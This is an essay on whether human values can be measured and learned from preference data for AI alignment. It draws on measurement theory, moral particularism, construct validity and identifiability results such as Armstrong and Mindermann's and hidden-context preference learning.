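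Such a reversal is possible but not necessarily plausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested experimentally how people space the points on such scales and found only mild departures from equal intervals. They then recomputed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers under different spacings. Most effects kept their direction, but their relative sizes changed. Stevens had allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal data because it often led to fruitful results, and the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting his categories dictate the choice of statistics. If annotators resemble survey respondents, a developer can place some trust in which of two replies has the better average, but less in a figure for how much warmth is worth a given loss of brevity.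 An algorithm that maximises average reward makes such trade-offs constantly.

Reward models get their intervals differently. The Bradley-Terry formula infers the distance between two replies from how often people choose one over the other, much as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 inferred distances between sensations from how often people confused them. The assumption that choice frequencies reflect distances can be tested. If 73% of judges prefer reply a to reply b, and 73% prefer b to c, the scores can fit the data only if 88% prefer a to c. Scores that pass this test may still reflect hidden context rather than how much better one reply is.

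A score can be useful even when no such structure underlies it. Suppes and Zinnes discuss instruments whose dials do not correspond to any established measurement, and give the example of a mental test score that predicts success at college. They say that the score is justified only by how well it predicts. A reward model that accurately predicts annotators' choices is justified in the same way, but its accuracy does not justify the claim that it measures how good the replies are.

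### Options that may have no order

The ordinal theorem depends on completeness, and the philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt that values are complete. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she uses an argument about small improvements, a form of which Joseph Raz had used earlier. Suppose a careful annotator judges that neither hospital message is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to the short message, such as correcting a misplaced comma, should make it better than the warm one. The annotator agrees that the correction improves the short message but still doesn't think it is better than the warm one. So neither original message is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Raz concluded from such cases that some options are incomparable. Chang thinks that the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on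 a par". She has since argued that AI systems should treat such choices differently.

Defenders of completeness have two main replies. Donald Regan holds that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, but we do not know which. Chang answers with the case of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastier. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely here, because the comparison concerns her own tastes. John Broome explains the cases by arguing that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate whether the coffee is better. Chang replies that people may settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but tossing a coin between two careers seems to leave something unresolved.

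The mathematics of measurement gives the ignorance reply some support. Listeners may find tone a as loud as tone b, and b as loud as c, but find a louder than c, because the differences between neighbouring tones are too small to notice. Suppes and Zinnes describe such judgments with an ordering called a semiorder, which a single scale with a fixed threshold can produce. If the short message scores 0, the warm message 0.6 and the corrected short message 1.2, and the annotator notices only differences greater than 1, she will report exactly the pattern in the small-improvement argument, although all three messages lie on a single scale.

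A more demanding test uses improved versions of both messages. Let S′ be a noticeably better version of the short message S, and W′ a noticeably better version of the warm message W. On a single scale with a fixed threshold, either S′ must be noticeably better than W or W′ must be noticeably better than S. If S scores at least as high as W, then S′ scores above W by more than the threshold. Otherwise W scores higher than S, so W′ scores above S by more than the threshold. If a careful annotator denied both, no such scale would fit her judgments. Someone who favours the ignorance reply could still say that the threshold is larger for unlike things, because people compare two teas more finely than a tea and a coffee.

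None of this settles whether parity exists, but forced choices are a problem either way. One message may be better without the annotator knowing which. If it is vague which message is better, several rankings are equally acceptable. If the messages are on a par, no ranking is correct. When annotators must mark one message as better, the record shows a preference in all three cases, and someone who reads only the record cannot distinguish that preference from a firm judgment.

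### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Even when annotators' judgments form a complete and transitive order, that order might reflect something other than helpfulness, such as politeness or length. Scientists faced a similar problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to know the temperature at each step, which already required a thermometer. Philosophers use the term "coordination problem" for the task of linking a measuring procedure to the quantity it measures.

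Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists escaped the circle. They started from the feeling of hot and cold, and accepted early instruments because these mostly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to find where feeling goes wrong, as when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. To give the instruments a numerical scale, scientists looked for events that always happen at the same temperature. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. The temperature of steam was steadier, and a Royal Society committee recommended using it in the 1770s.

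Thermometers with different fluids still disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose among them without knowing the true temperature, by requiring thermometers of one type to agree with one another when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Hasok Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

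People's considered judgments play the role in measuring values that sensations of hot and cold played in measuring temperature. A developer cannot check a reward score against an independent reading of helpfulness, but the history of temperature shows that this alone does not rule out measurement. The counterpart of Regnault's requirement is that ratings, comparisons and interviews should largely agree if they all measure the same value, and that an annotator should give the same judgments a week later, which annotators sometimes fail to do. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature through thermodynamics, which gave a reason to expect good thermometers to agree. The analogy weakens here, because no comparable theory explains why measures of helpfulness should agree, and people can agree because they share a prejudice.

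### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Psychologists faced the coordination problem when they tried to measure intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a thing a construct. An operationalisation is the choice of an observable quantity to stand for the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers should validate a measure through a "nomological network". *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains this as a pattern of predictions about what the construct should correlate with, what it should predict, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. For instance, a measure of trust should not simply track people's incomes.

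Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms from machine learning systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, as when a school district uses changes in pupils' test scores to measure how well a teacher teaches. They divide construct validity into several questions that an engineer can investigate. For a helpfulness score, an engineer would check whether it covers all the parts of helpfulness that matter, agrees with other measures of helpfulness, and avoids measuring other qualities. If the score rises whenever a reply gets longer, it may be measuring length. Jacobs and Wallach also treat the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, since people may change their behaviour once a score affects them.

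These tests need a prior idea of what the construct is. Psychologists can find that three well-being questionnaires correlate closely without showing that any of them measures what makes a life go well. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues, partly in joint work with Daniel Haybron, that validation in practice often relies on such correlations and avoids the ethical question of what well-being is. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) she also doubts that one construct could serve every purpose. An old friend, a social worker and a stranger who helps a woman up after a fall may all ask how she is doing, but what counts as "well" depends on who is asking and why. Rather than giving up on measuring well-being, Alexandrova recommends theories for particular groups, such as young children or people who care for sick relatives, and measures suited to each.

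Her position supports the view that context matters to value terms and offers a way to account for it. If "helpful" means one thing in a request for medical advice and another in a request for a poem, a developer can define and validate a separate construct for each. This becomes harder as the relevant differences become more personal. No one could validate a separate measure of helpfulness for daughters whose fathers beat them and whose brothers are pressing them to visit.

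### Attributes that stay the same when the context changes

Measurement is meant to strip away context, which is the best answer to the complaint that it does so. Dell and Rambachan describe a measure as a function that turns a complicated reality into a simpler representation. They recall Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose map was useless because it was as large as the empire itself. They judge a measure by whether it preserves the features that a particular inquiry needs.

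Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, quotes Michael Quinn Patton on the hospital records of his granddaughter's birth. The records give her weight, height and Apgar score (a rating of a newborn's muscle tone, pulse, reflexes, appearance and breathing), but not why her parents chose her name or what her arrival meant to the family. Malik uses the example to show what quantitative methods give up. But a midwife deciding whether a baby needs help to breathe doesn't need to know why the parents chose the name, and a score that varied with their reasons would be a worse measure of the baby's condition.

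A measure can safely omit the circumstances if the attribute does not change with them. A bag of flour has the same mass in any kitchen. Psychological attributes are less stable, and Luce and Suppes point out that experimenters usually keep conditions such as lighting and noise constant instead of recording them. Even so, judgments of simple stimuli can depend on the alternatives. When people had to identify which signal they had received, the estimated spread of their responses to one signal was about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two.

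The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that people's basic values are stable in the required sense. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports that he defines them as "trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles. The current version of his survey has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, including tradition, achievement, and care for the people one is close to. Each item briefly describes a person who considers some goal important, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale. Researchers average the three answers for each value, then subtract the respondent's average across all 57 items, so that someone who marks everything as important does not appear to have stronger values than everyone else. The result is a profile of the respondent's priorities, and computing it assumes that the six points on the scale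 are roughly equally spaced.

Schwartz's theory arranges the 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. It predicts that people who rank achievement and power highly should tend to rank concern for others lower, a prediction that could easily have been wrong. Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested the survey on more than 50,000 people in 49 cultural groups and reported in 2022 that the answers reproduced the predicted order around the circle. Most of the 19 scales were reliable in the great majority of groups. This is the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and it counts strongly against the claim that nothing about human values is measurable.

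The survey is less informative about behaviour. Anat Bardi and Schwartz found in 2003 that valuing stimulation or tradition was strongly related to acting on those values, but that the relation was weak for benevolence and security. They suggested that social norms lead people to act kindly whether or not they rank kindness highly. Yun and colleagues had twenty people chat with a bot for a month, then had a language model predict their survey answers. The predictions agreed moderately with the participants' answers once the researchers combined the items for each value, though the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, which is evidence that the predictions were persuasive, not that they were accurate.

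Suppose both daughters in the hospital case filled in the survey and had identical profiles, with care for close family near the top. Even if the profiles were accurate, one woman would still need the short message and the other the warm one. Schwartz's survey succeeds as measurement because its questions cover goals general enough to leave out particular fathers and hospitals. It therefore shows that people's general priorities can be measured, but not that a record of those priorities is enough to know how to act on them.

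### What alignment researchers have assumed

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that alignment researchers have mostly neither defined the construct of values nor tested its validity. They read 94 papers and answered 13 questions about how each one treated values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles. They also found that 90% treated values as measurable, by which they meant that values could be recorded as data "with negligible loss of precision".

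Some of these figures are unsurprising given how the sample was chosen. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. All four papers concern training on human feedback, so work that cites them would be likely to rely on preferences. The 2024 cut-off also excludes nearly two years of research before the review appeared. A paper can also train a model on preferences without claiming that they capture values precisely, as the InstructGPT paper does.

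The review is itself a measurement, and its reliability varies by question. Two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed 88.8% of the time on whether it treated values as measurable and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined them. They also coded whether each paper's account of values was "thin", meaning purely instrumental and calculative, or "thick", meaning descriptive and set in a social context. They adapted this distinction from anthropology. They classed 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick, but agreed on only 52.8% of these codings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.07. The figures for definitions and preferences are reasonable evidence about this group of papers, but the figures for thin and thick accounts are too unreliable to support much. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their questions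 were hard to reduce to two or three answers.

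## Whether value judgments follow a pattern that data could contain

A model trained on annotators' judgments will be applied to cases that none of the annotators saw. It can classify these well only if the judgments follow a pattern that also holds for new cases. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern exists. Generalists hold that moral thought depends on principles linking the facts of a case to a verdict. Particularists deny this, and some doubt that a description free of value words could capture what cruel acts, or right ones, have in common.

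Most moral particularists and generalists accept supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A complete non-moral description of a situation, if anyone could produce one, would therefore include everything its moral verdict depends on. But supervenience would hold even if nothing connected descriptions to verdicts except an endless list of every possible situation and its verdict. Such a list would not help someone judge a situation whose entry she had not read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides generally agree that the list would not amount to a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant facts and would explain nothing.

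### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from the example of kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and she does so for that reason rather than from blind habit or concern for her reputation. McDowell concludes that she has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception.

This sensitivity must cover more than other people's feelings. Sometimes a person's right matters more than the upset that respecting it will cause someone else. A kind person must be able to tell when that is so, which means kindness involves the same sensitivity as fairness. McDowell extends the point to all the virtues, which he regards as aspects of a single ability. An annotator in the hospital case who noticed only that the father would be hurt would favour a visit in both families, even though the daughter's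 right to stay away matters more in the violent one.

McDowell thinks that nobody could write down knowledge of how to behave as principles from which anyone who knew the facts could deduce what to do. He argues that however carefully a person drew up her rules, she would meet cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and this need not mean that she had changed her mind. He follows Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.

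McDowell thinks an unprejudiced reader should find this plausible, and he does not try to prove it. He argues against the prejudice that rational judgment must follow a rule that someone could formulate. In an example he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a man is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. However many correct numbers the man has written, he could still write 1004 and 1008 after 1000 and sincerely believe that he is doing the same thing as before. His past answers cannot prove that he has a mental mechanism that will keep him adding 2. If people can trust one another to continue a series without such proof, the lack of a formula in ethics is no reason to think that moral judgments are inconsistent.

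### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

McDowell also discussed thick concepts in 1981. These are concepts, such as cruel and tactful, that describe and evaluate at once. Non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes instead of reporting facts, hold that one can separate a thick concept into a description and an evaluation. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that, on their view, a person could master the descriptive part without making the evaluation. If "cruel" meant "causing avoidable suffering" plus disapproval, someone who did not disapprove could still pick out the cruel acts.

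McDowell doubts that this is always possible. A beating, a joke about a stammer and a long silence after a child asks whether her mother loves her can all be cruel, while a painful operation usually is not. There may be no way to group only the cruel acts together without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness. If it is true, someone who lacked the concept could memorise a long list of cruel acts and still not know which other acts belong on it.

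Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that values are shapeless. The weaker is that no value-free grouping is part of the meaning of a word like "cruel". Someone could still discover such a grouping later, as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common long after people had learned the word. The stronger is that no value-free similarity unites the cruel acts at all. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature, and notes that a similarity could exist even if it were too complex for anyone to express. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, values may be shapeless, and he replies that they equally may not be. He also argues that shapelessness is not peculiar to values, since pains or beliefs may likewise have nothing in common that one could specify without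 psychological terms.

Even the stronger version would not show that text lacks what a model needs. Writers who have mastered the word "cruel" use it in novels, complaints and apologies, so a language model does not have to work from value-free descriptions. A system that learned only from clicks or sensor readings would be at a disadvantage. A computer processes even a novel as a string of symbols, and one might argue that a calculation on symbols is value-free. If such a calculation still applied "cruel" correctly to one new case after another, it would be hard to maintain that cruel acts have something in common only from the viewpoint of people who share our values.

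### The same fact on both sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, defends the holism of reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On this doctrine, a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. His first example concerns belief. If something looks red to someone, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. The drug has reversed the original reason rather than supplied a stronger one on the other side.

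Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Being illegal usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. In the hospital case, suppose the father keeps asking for his daughter. This counts in favour of a visit if he wants to say goodbye, but against it if he wants to frighten her into obeying him again.

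Holism can look like a proof that no rule could cover all the cases, but the drug example shows otherwise. Let x be 1 if the thing looks red and −1 if it looks blue. Let d be 1 if the observer has not taken the drug and −1 if she has. Write the true colour as 1 for red and −1 for blue. Then

colour = x × d.

This rule is right in all four cases, although looking red counts in favour of red in two and against it in the other two. Holism does rule out a simpler rule, in which each fact has a fixed weight. Suppose a score ax + bd + c had to be positive for red things and negative for blue ones. Things are red when x and d are both 1 or both −1, and the scores for those two cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for the two blue cases also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

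Generalists have made the same point about ethics. On one reading of Kant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. This view is holistic, because the weight of happiness depends on context, but it still follows a principle. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His critics reply that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is, which holism leaves open.

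Neural networks can represent cases in which one fact reverses the effect of another, so holism is no obstacle to learning if the data include all the facts involved. But it makes omissions more serious. If every fact had a fixed weight, leaving one out could change the overall judgment, but each recorded fact would still count in the right direction. On a holistic view, an omission can make a recorded fact count in the wrong direction. If the data showed that the father was asking for his daughter, but not that he had been violent, a model would treat his request as a reason to visit. Holism therefore supports the claim that records omit relevant context better than it supports the claim that there is no pattern to learn.

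Dancy also distinguishes a reason from a condition that allows it to be one. A promise gives someone a reason to act only if nobody forced her to make it, but the absence of force is not itself a reason to do what she promised. A generalist can add such conditions to the principle about promises until no counterexample remains. Dancy thinks the resulting principle would guarantee that a reason is present but would not state the reason more fully. A model could predict every verdict correctly without drawing this distinction, though it might explain the verdicts poorly.

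### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She decides it was right when she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result. Particularists like such examples because new facts keep reversing the judgment. Jackson, Pettit and Smith emphasise that these facts are descriptive and that her judgment responds to them in an orderly way.

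Their main argument is about how people learn to make such judgments. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones, often in ways that others can follow and predict. If right acts had nothing in common at the descriptive level, the old cases would give no guidance about the new ones. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can say what it is.

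Suppose that only three yes-or-no facts about an act could matter. There would be eight kinds of act and, since each could be right or wrong, 2⁸ = 256 possible moral codes. A pupil who had learned the verdicts on seven kinds would have ruled out all but two codes, which would differ on the eighth kind. If all 256 codes had been equally likely at the start, her chance of getting the eighth verdict right would still be one half, as it was before she learned anything. With 20 such facts there would be 1,048,576 kinds of act, and learning the verdicts on a million of them would likewise not help her judge the remaining 48,576. People do much better than this with unfamiliar cases, so the codes they learn cannot be arbitrary lists of verdicts.

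The calculation also supports the particularists, because it shows that examples never determine the next verdict by themselves. The pupil must already tend to favour one continuation over another. McDowell, following Wittgenstein and Stanley Cavell, attributes that tendency to a shared form of life. People extend words in the same way because they have similar interests and feelings and find the same things funny or important. A child who learns the word "cruel" has already been hurt and comforted, and has watched other people's faces when it happened to them. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Nate Jackson explains that particularists therefore think of moral education as training people to notice the features that matter in a situation.

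A common form of life is a good explanation of why people agree without a formula, but if it reliably leads them to the same verdicts, those verdicts still follow a pattern that an observer might learn. McDowell would doubt that an outsider could learn it. Language models are unusual outsiders because they have had no childhood but have processed a vast amount of writing by people who did.

Dancy instead compares moral knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and". Competent speakers understand it in "two and two make four", in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and when a parent who finds a child downstairs at night begins, "And what do you think you are doing?" He denies that these uses share a core meaning. Speakers know a range of uses and can recognise new ones. An experienced judge similarly learns from past moral cases what a fact might contribute to a new case, but not what it must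 contribute. This comparison makes it harder to use particularism against machine learning. Language models have learned to handle all these uses of "and" from examples in text, so if moral competence is similar, it may be learnable in the same way.

Other critics question how much moral skill needs explaining. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person could be reliable across the full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the replies that few people are as wise as this argument assumes and that a wide-ranging skill can still fail in entirely new circumstances. Both may be true, but neither helps a developer much, because annotators have no reliable verdicts to record where human judgment fails.

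### Patterns that no one can state and patterns that no one can learn

McDowell's claim that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows concerns whether a pattern can be stated as a rule, but a developer who trains a model on examples needs to know whether the model could learn the pattern from them. Face recognition shows that a pattern can be learnable even when nobody can state it. A pattern can also be statable but not learnable from examples. For instance, a short computer program can use a secret key to answer yes or no to every number it receives. The program and key would fit on one page, but if the program uses a good cipher, an outsider who has seen millions of its answers will be no better than chance at predicting the next one.

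If value judgments were unlearnable in that way, training a model on more examples would not improve its judgments on new cases. The lack of a rule that can be stated mainly affects people who want to govern an AI system by written principles or check its judgments against an agreed standard.

A trained network is a finite procedure, made up of numbers and fixed instructions for combining them. If McDowell is right that mechanically applying any set of rules will eventually go wrong, perhaps the network will too. But he was writing about principles that a person could use as premises in an argument, and the exceptions to those principles are weak evidence about a procedure with billions of adjustable parts. Even if his claim did extend to networks, it would show only that a network must make a mistake somewhere. People also make moral mistakes, and the argument does not imply that a network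 would make more.

Philosophers can show by argument that neither holism nor the lack of a formula makes value judgments unlearnable, and that a learner cannot learn from examples unless it tends to generalise in some ways rather than others. But researchers must test a particular model on new cases to find out whether it generalises as people do and how many examples it would need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers probably cannot settle even the stronger version of shapelessness by theorising about moral concepts alone.

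### Whether a benchmark could measure ethics

Developers usually compare models with a benchmark, a dataset with a way of scoring a model's performance on it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. One of their examples is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose between outcomes of unavoidable car accidents, such as killing passengers or pedestrians. A developer could score a self-driving car by how closely its choices matched the players' average choices. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this would measure agreement with what some people say they want, which may not be what is right. They add that moral dilemmas are especially unsuitable as test questions, because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer.

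Their general argument has two parts. The first is that a benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with, so an ethics benchmark presupposes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Emotivists, for example, think that moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark has nothing to measure. The second part is that an ethics benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because the world contains endlessly many situations, including rare ones that no dataset will cover, which engineers call the long tail.

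The argument does not depend on denying moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni say they take no position on whether such facts exist, and the long-tail argument assumes that they do. Without that denial, the first part shows only that researchers who call a high-scoring model "ethical" are relying on an assumption they have not defended, not that a benchmark is impossible. If there are moral facts and the annotators know some of them, a benchmark made from those cases would measure something about ethics even if no one had defended the assumption. The claim that a benchmark is impossible therefore depends on the long-tail argument.

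The long tail affects every test of an open-ended ability, including driving tests and medical examinations, yet such tests can still be informative. Suppose a model makes no errors on n cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 3,000 cases without an error one can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But a chatbot that answered a million such requests a day could still make up to 1,000 errors daily, and the test would not show which requests they were. As LaCroix and Luccioni point out, a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, whereas a mistake in an unfamiliar moral situation can harm someone. The risk of such errors is a strong reason not to certify a model as ethical because of its score,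 but a much weaker reason to deny that the score measures anything, since one model may do better than another on the common cases.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because values always belong to someone, so researchers would have to specify whose they mean. This avoids the dispute about moral facts, because a reply can fit or not fit what the woman in the hospital case cares about even if there are no moral facts. The long tail remains a problem, because no dataset will contain every situation her values apply to.

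## What mathematics says can be inferred from choices

No dataset covers every situation, but mathematicians can set that problem aside by assuming a learner has unlimited data of a given kind. Anything the learner still cannot work out is missing from that kind of data. A quantity is identifiable if such data would determine its value.

If a person sees everything relevant and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, her choices determine her score for every option, apart from a constant added to all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Each difference in scores gives a different probability under the formula, so if she picks the warm hospital message 88% of the time, its score must be about 2 higher than the alternative's. The theorem's assumptions can fail because she may not see everything that matters,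 the link between what she wants and what she chooses may be unknown, or her choices may not all come from one set of scores.

Proofs that something cannot be identified usually follow a pattern that *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states in general form. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same data but call for different actions, as the two daughters' situations do. A procedure that has only the data must behave the same way in both. If it picks the first action with probability q, it picks the second with probability at most 1 − q, so in one of the two worlds it picks the wrong action at least half the time. More data of the same kind cannot improve this.

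### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how people turn wants into choices. They describe a person by a reward R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses as well as her good sense. They suppose that an observer already knows her complete behaviour π, meaning what she would do in every state, and is looking for a pair that explains it:

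p(R) = π.

Now define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman can visit her father, phone him or stay away, and she always stays away. She may value staying away at 1, phoning at 0 and visiting at −1, and always choose the option she values most. Or she may value visiting at 1, phoning at 0 and staying away at −1, and always choose the option she values least. If staying away became impossible, she would phone him in either case. Watching her in new circumstances cannot show which explanation is right.

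Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner (the process that turns a reward into behaviour) could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. An AI system that tried to serve a person without further assumptions could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, under some possible reward it would fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

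There is much less ambiguity if the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for noisily rational people whose environment and discounting of the future are known. Under the theorem, their behaviour determines their reward except for a "potential", which works like a deposit that a person receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. These deposits do not affect what the person does in that environment. They can affect predictions for a different one, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experiments in several environments may then identify the reward.

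When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. This does not help, because turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some useless explanations are also about as short as any explanation could be. One is that the woman wants nothing and her planner is just a description of what she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A few lines of code can build either explanation from π, and no explanation can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward produces π.

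A sensible explanation has to include the policy π and also which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can raise the price that people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would need to quantify many such biases.

The second reason, that sensible explanations are more complex than useless ones, is weaker than the first because Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Both reasons require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program. Even without the conjecture, the argument from minus signs shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a set of wants from its opposite.

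Everyone believes that people don't always choose what they like least, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this belief doesn't come from observed behaviour. They call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and conclude that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. McDowell's idea of a shared form of life would explain this agreement.

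Preference data have a version of the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a choice depends on the annotator's scores v, on how much attention she pays, and on a default, such as a habit of picking the longer reply:

log-odds of choosing i over j = attention × (vᵢ − vⱼ) + default.

If annotators choose the warm message 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2. With attention fixed at 1, a true lead of 2 and no default would explain this. So would a true lead of −1 and a default of 3, which would mean annotators think the short message is better. Any scores fit the data if we can adjust the default to make up the difference. But if we assume there are no defaults, the choices show which reply annotators think is better, though not by how much.

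Researchers can also test their assumptions about people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning how people behave from tasks where the reward is already known. One earlier project estimated people's driving skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. Applying the result in another setting requires assuming that people make similar errors in both, which is plausible for two driving tasks but less so for driving and family quarrels.

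### Choices pooled over hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, keep a simple link between wants and choices but replace the single set of scores with values that depend on context. The value of an option a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she followed. The reward model receives a but not z. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison against the other options.

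To see why, write û(a) for the learned score of option a and p(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. Training reaches its best fit when, for every option a,

the sum over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = the sum over b of p(a, b).

The model must predict the right total number of wins for each option. A higher score raises an option's predicted chance of beating each rival, so the scores must rank the options in order of their actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

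With two options, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first. Suppose a chatbot's users fall into two groups that value two replies as follows, and each user always chooses the reply she values more.

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Each group gets its favourite | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Reply A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, and a chatbot that always gives it averages only 0.6. Recording each user's group would allow an average of 1.0, if the chatbot also has that information when it replies. It would then need data only on which reply each group prefers, not on how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not see information about Pell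 Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot leave out information that a poorer minority badly needs.

No algorithm could recover the averages from these comparisons alone. Imagine instead that the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. Reply A still wins 60% of comparisons, but now it has the higher average, 0.96 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every algorithm that uses only such comparisons will, in some cases, rank options wrongly by average value.

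They also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, and that variation is not too unusual, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Annotators' random mistakes therefore do little damage when there is enough data. The damage comes from differences that affect some replies more than others, as family history does in the hospital case.

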